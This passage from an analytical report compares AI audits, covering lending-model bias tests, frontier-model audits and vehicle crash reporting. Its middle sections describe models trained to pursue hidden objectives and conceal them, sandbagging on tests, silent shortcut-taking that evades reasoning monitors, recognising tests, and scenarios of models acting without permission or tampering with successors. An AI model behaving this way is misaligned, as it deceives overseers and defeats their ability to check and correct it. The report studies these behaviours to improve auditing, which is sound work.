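Mistral-7B refused 20.9 percent of the New York applications in both Hispanic and white tracts, but the reasons it gave differed. When it refused both versions of an application, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic-tract version and 2.56 for the white-tract version. It gave "other" as a reason for 51.3 percent of the Hispanic-tract versions and 7.7 percent of the white-tract versions. These percentages come from at most 78 applications, but Mistral-7B used "other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 11 of the 15 comparisons.

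Applicants can use the reasons to see what to fix before applying again. "Other" gives an applicant nothing to fix or dispute, and Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons. A test that compared only decisions would have missed this difference.

Llama-Open-Finance-8B's reasons for refusal sometimes included credit history, although the prompts contained none. Among the applications from Black tracts in Georgia that it refused in both versions, the reasons included credit history for 52.6 percent with the original tract and 45.9 percent with the white tract. The difference suggests that the model associated the neighborhood with bad credit. The high rates in both versions also show that its reasons were unreliable whichever tract was listed.

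Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with those that the real lenders had reported. They divided the number of reasons that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on either. If a lender cited only debt and a model cited debt, collateral and "other", the score would be one-third. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. These low scores suggest that the models were not simply copying lenders' past reasoning. They don't prove that the models were wrong, because lenders had seen credit scores and other facts that the models lacked, and lenders' stated reasons are not always reliable.

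### Instructions to be fair

The researchers tested three additional instructions. One told the model to make unbiased decisions that complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, another told it to ignore the neighborhood, and the third gave it the role of a fair-lending examiner. The table shows the average gap in refusal rates between the minority-tract and white-tract versions, in percentage points.

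| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Follow credit law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighborhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighborhood halved its gap, but no instruction narrowed the gap for all four models. The averages weight all 15 comparisons equally, although one covers only 44 pairs and another covers 1,690, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

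The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave. When told to follow credit law, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer specific reasons for minority tracts and chose "other" more often. Across all four models, "other" was significantly more common for minority tracts in 35 of 60 comparisons, up from 20. When Llama-3.1-8B was told to ignore the neighborhood, its gap in decisions narrowed, but it began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts. A company that checked only refusal rates would have counted the narrower gap as a clear improvement.

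An earlier experiment was more encouraging, because telling the language models to ignore race almost eliminated their bias. Donald Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 applications from the 2022 HMDA data and made 6,000 versions with different credit scores and a stated race for the applicant. According to *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024), a press release from Lehigh University, Black applicants without that instruction needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for GPT-4 Turbo to recommend approval equally often.

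Developers have since replaced the models that Bowen and colleagues tested, so the 120-point figure is mainly of historical interest. The bias was also easier to correct in their study because race appeared on one labeled line, which a model can be told to ignore, while a neighborhood description mixes racial composition with income. Different models and prompts could also explain why instructions worked better in 2024. Even then, bias varied widely between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the most, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 had almost none.

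### How far the results apply to real lenders

Agarwal and colleagues used only applications that lenders had refused, so their results don't show how the models would treat the stronger applications that lenders approve, which make up most of the market. Bowen and colleagues found the most bias against risky applicants, so the gap among all applicants might well be smaller.

The researchers also put the neighborhood's racial makeup in the prompt, which a careful lender would not do. The prompts lacked credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighborhood. Three of the models received their prompts in a different chat format from the one used in their training, which may have changed how they responded to the fairness instructions. The researchers did not test any real lender's system or the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to use.

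Within these limits, the test gives much stronger evidence of cause than HMDA data can. It compares each applicant with one who is identical except for the neighborhood description, so any change in the decision must come from that description. This rules out the objection critics could always raise to the Boston study, that white and minority applicants differed in some other way.

However, a counterfactual test measures only the effect of whichever fact the tester changes. If a lender deleted the two neighborhood lines, both versions would be identical and the gap in this test would be zero. The model could still refuse minority applicants more often because of their debts or incomes, as in Gillis's simulations. Bank A would pass a counterfactual test on race while refusing Black applicants at twice the white rate. An auditor would have to run the model on a realistic population of applicants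 to find that disparity before release.

None of these researchers checked whether their test had predicted the model's results once it was in use. The nearest evidence comes from the mortgage data studied by Bhutta and colleagues, where the racial gap in the underwriting software's recommendations was almost the same as the gap in lenders' refusals. Testing the software on those applicants would have predicted the overall gap in refusals almost exactly.

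That agreement was partly luck, because lenders often departed from the software's recommendations. A test of the software alone would have missed the lenders' additional rules, their staff's decisions, and anyone whom a broker or loan officer had discouraged from applying.

Language models are also harder to test because a lender can change how they behave without retraining them. Adding a single instruction changed Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 points to as little as 5.6 or as much as 14.1. An auditor who tests the developer's model therefore can't assume the result holds for every lender that uses it. Each lender would need to test the model with its own instructions, and again whenever it changed them.

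## Audits of how advanced AI models are developed

A lender's underwriting software is used for one task, so a tester knows which decisions to check. People use the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) in thousands of ways, and nobody can assemble a realistic sample of all of them. Auditors of these models therefore also look for the causes of bad behavior, including aims and habits that the developer never meant to train.

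One argument for auditing how AI models are developed is that some harms are too serious to let happen and then learn from. Lenders refuse people every day, and a settlement can compensate some of them years later. But if an AI system helped someone build a biological weapon, an outcome report of even one case would come too late.

Serious harm could also happen before there is any public use to report, because AI companies use new models internally, often long before release. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behavior, warns in its post *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model with unintended aims might start running without permission inside the company developing it, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo also objects to the common practice of testing only the final version, shortly before release. It cites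 an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says the incident arose much earlier in development.

Many risks also depend on a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to warnings. An auditor can check these directly, whereas outcome data would reveal a gap in the monitoring only after it had missed something.

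### What each kind of access lets auditors see

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What the auditor still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the model answers chosen prompts | Why it answers that way, and how it would answer other prompts |
| Written reasoning | The steps a model writes out before it answers, including signs of cheating | Anything that affects the answer without appearing in the text |
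| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Activity inside the model, and how it responds to further training | What the developer rewarded, and why |
| Training data and records | Which behavior the training encouraged | How staff use and monitor the model |
| Internal documents | The developer's own tests, incidents and estimates | Whatever nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | How procedures work in practice, and where staff disagree | What staff don't know or won't say |

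Outside testers used to be able to do little more than query a model. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5 in 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR could also read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), reading it helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating on tasks. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model, which made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

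Later reviews drew on more internal information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR an unredacted draft of its report, internal documents and written answers, and let it interview staff. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies approved what METR could disclose.

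### Models with planted faults

Researchers can test whether audits work by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about supposed flaws in the automated scoring system used in its training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit other flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of getting high scores. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

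Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three found the hidden aim, and all three could examine the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only send it queries. This is direct evidence that access matters, but because only one team had limited access, nobody can tell how much of its failure was due to access and how much to skill or luck.

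Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They built 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the targets learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained each target not to confess, using one of two methods.

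The auditor investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. The researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the target's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
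| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |

Some tools made the auditor perform worse. After reading the standard test results, it asked the target fewer questions of its own, and many of those followed leads from the results. The honesty tool often led targets to report faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

Access to the model's internals helped less than the first experiment might suggest. On targets that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On targets with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Unlike the successful teams in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, this auditor never saw the training data, which may have helped those teams more than access to the model's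 internals did. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also a small model even in 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

The way the target models were trained affected success as much as the auditing tools did. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest kind of target to 22.2 percent on the hardest. Nobody knows which kind a real fault would resemble, so a developer can't quote a single detection rate for its audits. The success rates also overstate how well audits would work in practice, because a developer would have to check up to nine wrong guesses for each right one. And since every target had a planted behavior, the experiment couldn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a normal model.

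*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included normal models as well as models that sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability in a test. Sandbagging could make a dangerous model look safe. One group of researchers, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. The other three performed normally but had harmless oddities, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious.

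A second group had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging, using the models' answers and internal activity. They caught one of the two sandbagging models but also flagged all three normal ones, so they classified only one of the five correctly. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models further. They then caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin would average two and a half.

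Further training worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants an accurate score can give every model this training without deciding which ones to suspect.

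These results come from one team and a handful of models that other researchers had deliberately made hard to catch. Faults that arise by accident may be easier to find, although Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that reasons about its own strategy could be harder to catch. Still, the false alarms suggest that auditors with more access will not always identify causes correctly. The mortgage screens also produced many false flags, but examiners could check them against loan files.

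### A training error at Google

Some faults can be explained only by someone with training records. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one such fault at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning during a training run. A model takes a shortcut when it gets a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

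The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent during the run, but features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

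Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the total rose by the same 26 percent, it would take 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, but anyone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

Usage totals would not have revealed the cause. The run was small and never part of a product, so it had no users to report on. If the same mistake had reached a product, many of the shortcuts would have counted as completed tasks, because the program passed its tests. Even if a report had counted the extra shortcuts, readers could have attributed them to harder tasks, different customers or a dozen changes in training.

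Google's researchers could look up what the penalty applied to and compare the run with a similar one in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. In that second run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them in the first. It's weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26 percent rise in shortcuts, since models may learn to take more of them during training anyway. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

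The company itself found this error and chose to publish it. An outside auditor who had only the finished Gemini models would not have known the run existed.

### An understated speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports to explain how dangerous its models might be. One of the risks is that AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. METR (2026), an outside auditor, reviewed the February report and objected that the company's argument about this risk left out the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do the research entirely by itself.

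In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

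Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public statement could have been literally true. The statement mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

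This finding required access to internal documents, because data on customer outcomes would not include the speed of a company's research. A standard reporting form might also have helped. HMDA makes lenders enter a number in each field, and a form with fields for the estimated factor and its range would have left Anthropic less room to choose a reassuring description, although someone would first have had to think of including those fields.

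METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

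Critics of the Boston Fed study could reanalyze its data themselves. For the Anthropic assessment, the public has to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR considers ambiguous.

### The terms of embedded access

METR now has staff inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would be useful to criminals or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators instead of publishing it. Anthropic also requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company. OpenAI announced a similar program a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

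The table combines these announcements with details from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
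|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Much like an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Limited to a scope agreed with each group |
| Power over publication | The company can't veto the findings | Assessors publish independently, but the company can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | The company can require it for certain sensitive information | The company can redact confidential information |
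| Openness about limits | METR can disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing good assessors but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise.

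The right to block a report has mattered less so far than the right to redact one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. The heavy redactions came two weeks later, in the assessment for which METR had seen far more. Evaluators with deeper access learn more of what a company wants to keep secret, so better access doesn't automatically give the public better information.

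This kind of audit also takes too much work to use everywhere. Apollo's pilot will take two person-years to study one type of risk at one company. The same effort at each of the 4,782 institutions that reported under HMDA for 2025 would take more than 9,500 person-years. Such audits make more sense for the few developers whose models thousands of other organisations use, since correcting a fault in one of those models corrects it for every organisation that uses it.

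### When a model recognises a test

An advanced AI model can often pick up signs that a prompt comes from a tester rather than a real user, and it may then behave differently. Mortgage regulators never had this problem with loan software. Apollo Research lists it among the limits of testing finished models, and reports that its joint work with OpenAI demonstrated that awareness of being evaluated affects how models behave.

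After n tests without a failure, the rule of three normally puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Suppose, however, that the model recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining tests are evidence about real use, so the limit rises to about 3/[(1 − q) × n]. If the model recognises nine tests in ten, the limit is ten times as high, so 10,000 tests without a failure would still allow for up to 300,000 failures in 100 million uses instead of 30,000. If the model recognises every test, more testing doesn't help.

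Underreporting has the same effect on outcome data, where the unknown quantity is the share of harms that people report. An auditor rarely knows q either. Reading the model's reasoning gives some idea of it, because a model may write that it seems to be in a test. But this works only if the reasoning is accurate, and Google's training error accidentally made a model's reasoning less informative about its conduct.

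Records of a model's ordinary work are a better check than tests, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Part of Apollo's pilot is to find out whether models try to undermine human control while OpenAI's staff are using them. Bank examiners apply the same principle when they review files on loan applications that the bank decided months before their visit. Such records are a form of outcome data, but only insiders and invited auditors can see them.

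### Invitations and expiry dates

AI developers decided which evaluators to invite, negotiated the scope and kept the right to redact, whereas a bank can't refuse its examiner. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators, but a pledge leaves most of the terms to the company. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has some reason to avoid a quarrel with the developer. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is evidence that this hasn't silenced it, at least on a question where their views were close.

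Audits also go out of date quickly. The risk report that METR reviewed in the spring covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had. METR's verdict on the August report came out in November and concerned models from mid-July.

Even if the model stays the same, its use can change after release. Deployers add their own instructions, connect the model to email or payment systems, and find customers the developer never considered. In the counterfactual tests of lending models, one extra instruction could halve a gap or widen it. An auditor based at the developer can examine the model as released, but would need records from the hospital or bank using it to learn what it did there.

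## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency that investigates vehicle defects, has required companies to report crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or help a person drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which imposes this requirement, is the closest existing counterpart to HMDA for physical harm by AI. A mortgage lender files a line for every application, but a vehicle company files only when there is a crash, so the data leave out trips without one.

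### Who reports and which crashes count

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must keep watching the road. The order applies to the manufacturers and operators it names (106 in May 2026), not to private owners.

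A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, which covers crashes just after the software hands control back to a driver. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice renewing the order, sets out the current terms:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
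|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage only | Report by the 15th of the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

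The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, only introduced a new web form. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) explains that the original order required reports of serious crashes within a day, and that the second amendment allowed five days for less serious ones from May 2023. The third, in force since June 2025, dropped the one-day deadline. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the deadline kept company staff on call at weekends, although the agency often took several days to follow up.

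The third amendment also exempted many minor crashes from reporting and stopped requiring companies to file a report for months with no crashes to report. A company can now hide a crash by filing nothing, whereas before it had to state falsely that it had none. As a result, nobody can tell from the data whether a company that filed nothing had no crashes to report or failed to report one.

NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, so the public sees them much sooner than HMDA data. The agency removes personal details and anything companies claim is confidential business information. The original order let companies make that claim for the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash, which can be the only explanation of what went wrong.

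The agency expects companies to submit about 9,600 filings a year, including updates, at a total cost of $2.4 million. That is about $250 per filing, far more than the 47 cents per application that HMDA's newer fields cost a large lender. The total is small because companies file only after a crash.

### What the reports helped to find

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. It had identified four reports under the order of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are too few to calculate a useful rate, but poor visibility in all four suggested a possible cause.

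Reports played a smaller part in another case. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation, but it would have known about the crash without the report. The order may still have encouraged Waymo to notify the agency early, because the company had to disclose the crash within days.

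A cluster of similar crashes can justify an investigation even if nobody knows the crash rate, because regulators can ask why a system failed to stop for a stationary vehicle without knowing how many miles people drove with it. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating comma.ai and its driver-assistance software, openpilot, over five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

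### The school buses that Waymo passed

The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause one. In 2026 NHTSA rejected a proposal to add near misses because it would create extra work for companies.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around it and past its extended stop arm. A local television station aired video of the incident. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason for the investigation and lists no crashes. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

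Waymo had also detected the problem through its own monitoring. Its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), traces the fault to an August 20 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. In some cars, the software wrongly identified the car as blocking the bus and moved it to clear the way. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault but no collisions.

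Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the fix. On January 12, 2026, a car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the incident from video.

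In November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation into Waymo, this time into whether the company's fix for school-bus violations had worked. By then, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools had documented six. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

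The first evidence to reach regulators came from a television station and school staff. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record passing cars. A city without such cameras could have had as many violations and never counted them. Even with a full count, calculating the violation rate would require the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered.

Other harms fall outside the definition of a crash. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, for example, can delay a patient's care by several minutes without hitting anything. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

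### Crashes without miles

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. Here are two invented robotaxi companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in a year | 60 | 12 |
| Miles driven | 50 million | 4 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.2 | 3.0 |

B crashes two and a half times as often as A per mile, but the public file would contain only the first row, which makes A look five times as dangerous as B. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in rates, because if the companies were equally safe, B would have 12 or more of the 72 crashes less than 1% of the time.

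The number of crashes can also be wrong. Before the 2025 amendment, a car's manufacturer, the developer of its software and the company operating it might each have had to report the same crash. If three companies reported each of B's 12 crashes, the data would contain 36 entries. Analysts can remove duplicates by matching dates and places, but this takes time and some judgment.

Companies also differ in how they learn of crashes. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and gets data from their sensors. A carmaker that sells cars to the public may have to rely on complaints and lawsuits if the cars don't send it data. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one hears of 90 and the other of 30. The first will appear to have had three times as many crashes as the second.

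Even a company with good data can report late. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. The agency refused in its May 2026 notice. It regards the order as an early-warning system for defects rather than a way to compare companies. It can also ask for mileage once an investigation begins.

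That defense is reasonable when the goal is to find defects like the ones suspected in the Tesla case. But the agency then has to use counts that partly reflect companies' size to choose which ones to investigate. Reporting mileage would take robotaxi companies little extra work. If each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report automated-driving crashes spent two hours a month on it, the order's total workload would rise by about 8 percent. Mileage for driver-assistance systems would be harder to collect because the cars belong to customers. Carmakers that publish crash rates for these systems use their own definitions, and Goodall (2023) argues that their figures can't be meaningfully compared with other data until the definitions of crashes and miles are consistent.

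### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it files under the order and compares them with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas. It adjusts the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table gives crashes per million miles.

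| Result of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the about 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to police, which makes its own rate look better by comparison. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower, so an error in the adjustment couldn't account for most of the difference.

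*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, checked the comparison using robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024. According to a summary by the researchers' employer, IIHS (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), they removed hundreds of redundant records from the order's data, along with incidents that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation on, which left 736 crashes. Because human crash data mostly come from police records, they then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22 percent met this standard.

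Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but Waymo's cars had driven little there. For injury crashes, the overall rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

The researchers' judgments about which crashes people would report to the police could have shifted the 68 percent figure, but Waymo would have needed about three times as many qualifying crashes to match the human rate. Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on mileage supplied by Waymo. They couldn't calculate a rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other company because none published its mileage.

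The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark for whether replacing typical drivers would reduce injuries, but a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. In other research, Waymo compares its software with an attentive driver, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate the same way. The cities also have little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance.

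Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo had driven its 271 million miles without a death, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.1 per 100 million, by the rule of three.

A low overall crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses during the period these figures cover.

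### What Cruise left out

A company can also file a crash report on time and leave out the most important fact. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

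Cruise's report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but not the dragging, although some employees already knew about it. Employees also showed regulators video of the crash without pointing out what happened after the car stopped. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that internet problems had interrupted the video in some meetings and that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing the events themselves.

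California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the whole video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024, and California's utilities regulator, which licenses paid rides, fined it $112,500. Cruise also admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits was much more serious. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

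To detect that a company's written account of a crash leaves out an event, a regulator needs a separate record, such as the car's video or a police report. Bank of America could find its false HMDA entries by comparing loan officers, but no statistical screen would reveal a single omission in one account. NHTSA compares company reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, but in 2026 it declined to require independent verification because this would delay the reports. It could avoid that delay by accepting the report first and requiring the company to send the complete video of any injury crash soon afterward.

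### Whether permits or safety cases would have found the faults

In August 2023, before the crash, California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The permit process had not revealed that a car might pull over with a person trapped underneath.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by test results, that a system is safe enough to use on public roads. One might have revealed the fault before the crash. The people preparing it could have asked how the car would locate a person after a collision, and then tested this with a dummy. They wouldn't have needed public crash data, but they would have had to think of the situation. After the crash, one complete recording was enough to reveal the fault, and Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles the following month.

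The first school-bus fault was different because a software update introduced it, so a permit issued before August 2025 could not have covered it. Waymo assesses each release before its cars use it, but that assessment did not stop the faulty one. An outside tester could have checked every release on a track with a stopped school bus, since that situation is easy to foresee. But the test would have caught the fault only if it recreated the conditions in which the software registered the car as blocking the bus. NHTSA plans to seek public comment on repeatable tests of driving ability and on measures for tracking results on the road, according to a rulemaking notice published by OMB, the White House budget office.

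Even a good test of the software could have missed the cause of the January incident in Austin. The car stopped for the bus and sent the right query, but the person who responded was mistaken.

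## Published figures on hiring tools and insurance denials

Vehicle companies must report crashes but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates. Two other American schemes require organisations to publish rates. In New York City, employers that use certain hiring software must post figures on how applicants of each race and sex fare. Since March 2026, many health insurers have had to publish how often they refuse requests to approve care in advance. Under both schemes, the public sees only aggregate figures, not individual records like HMDA's.

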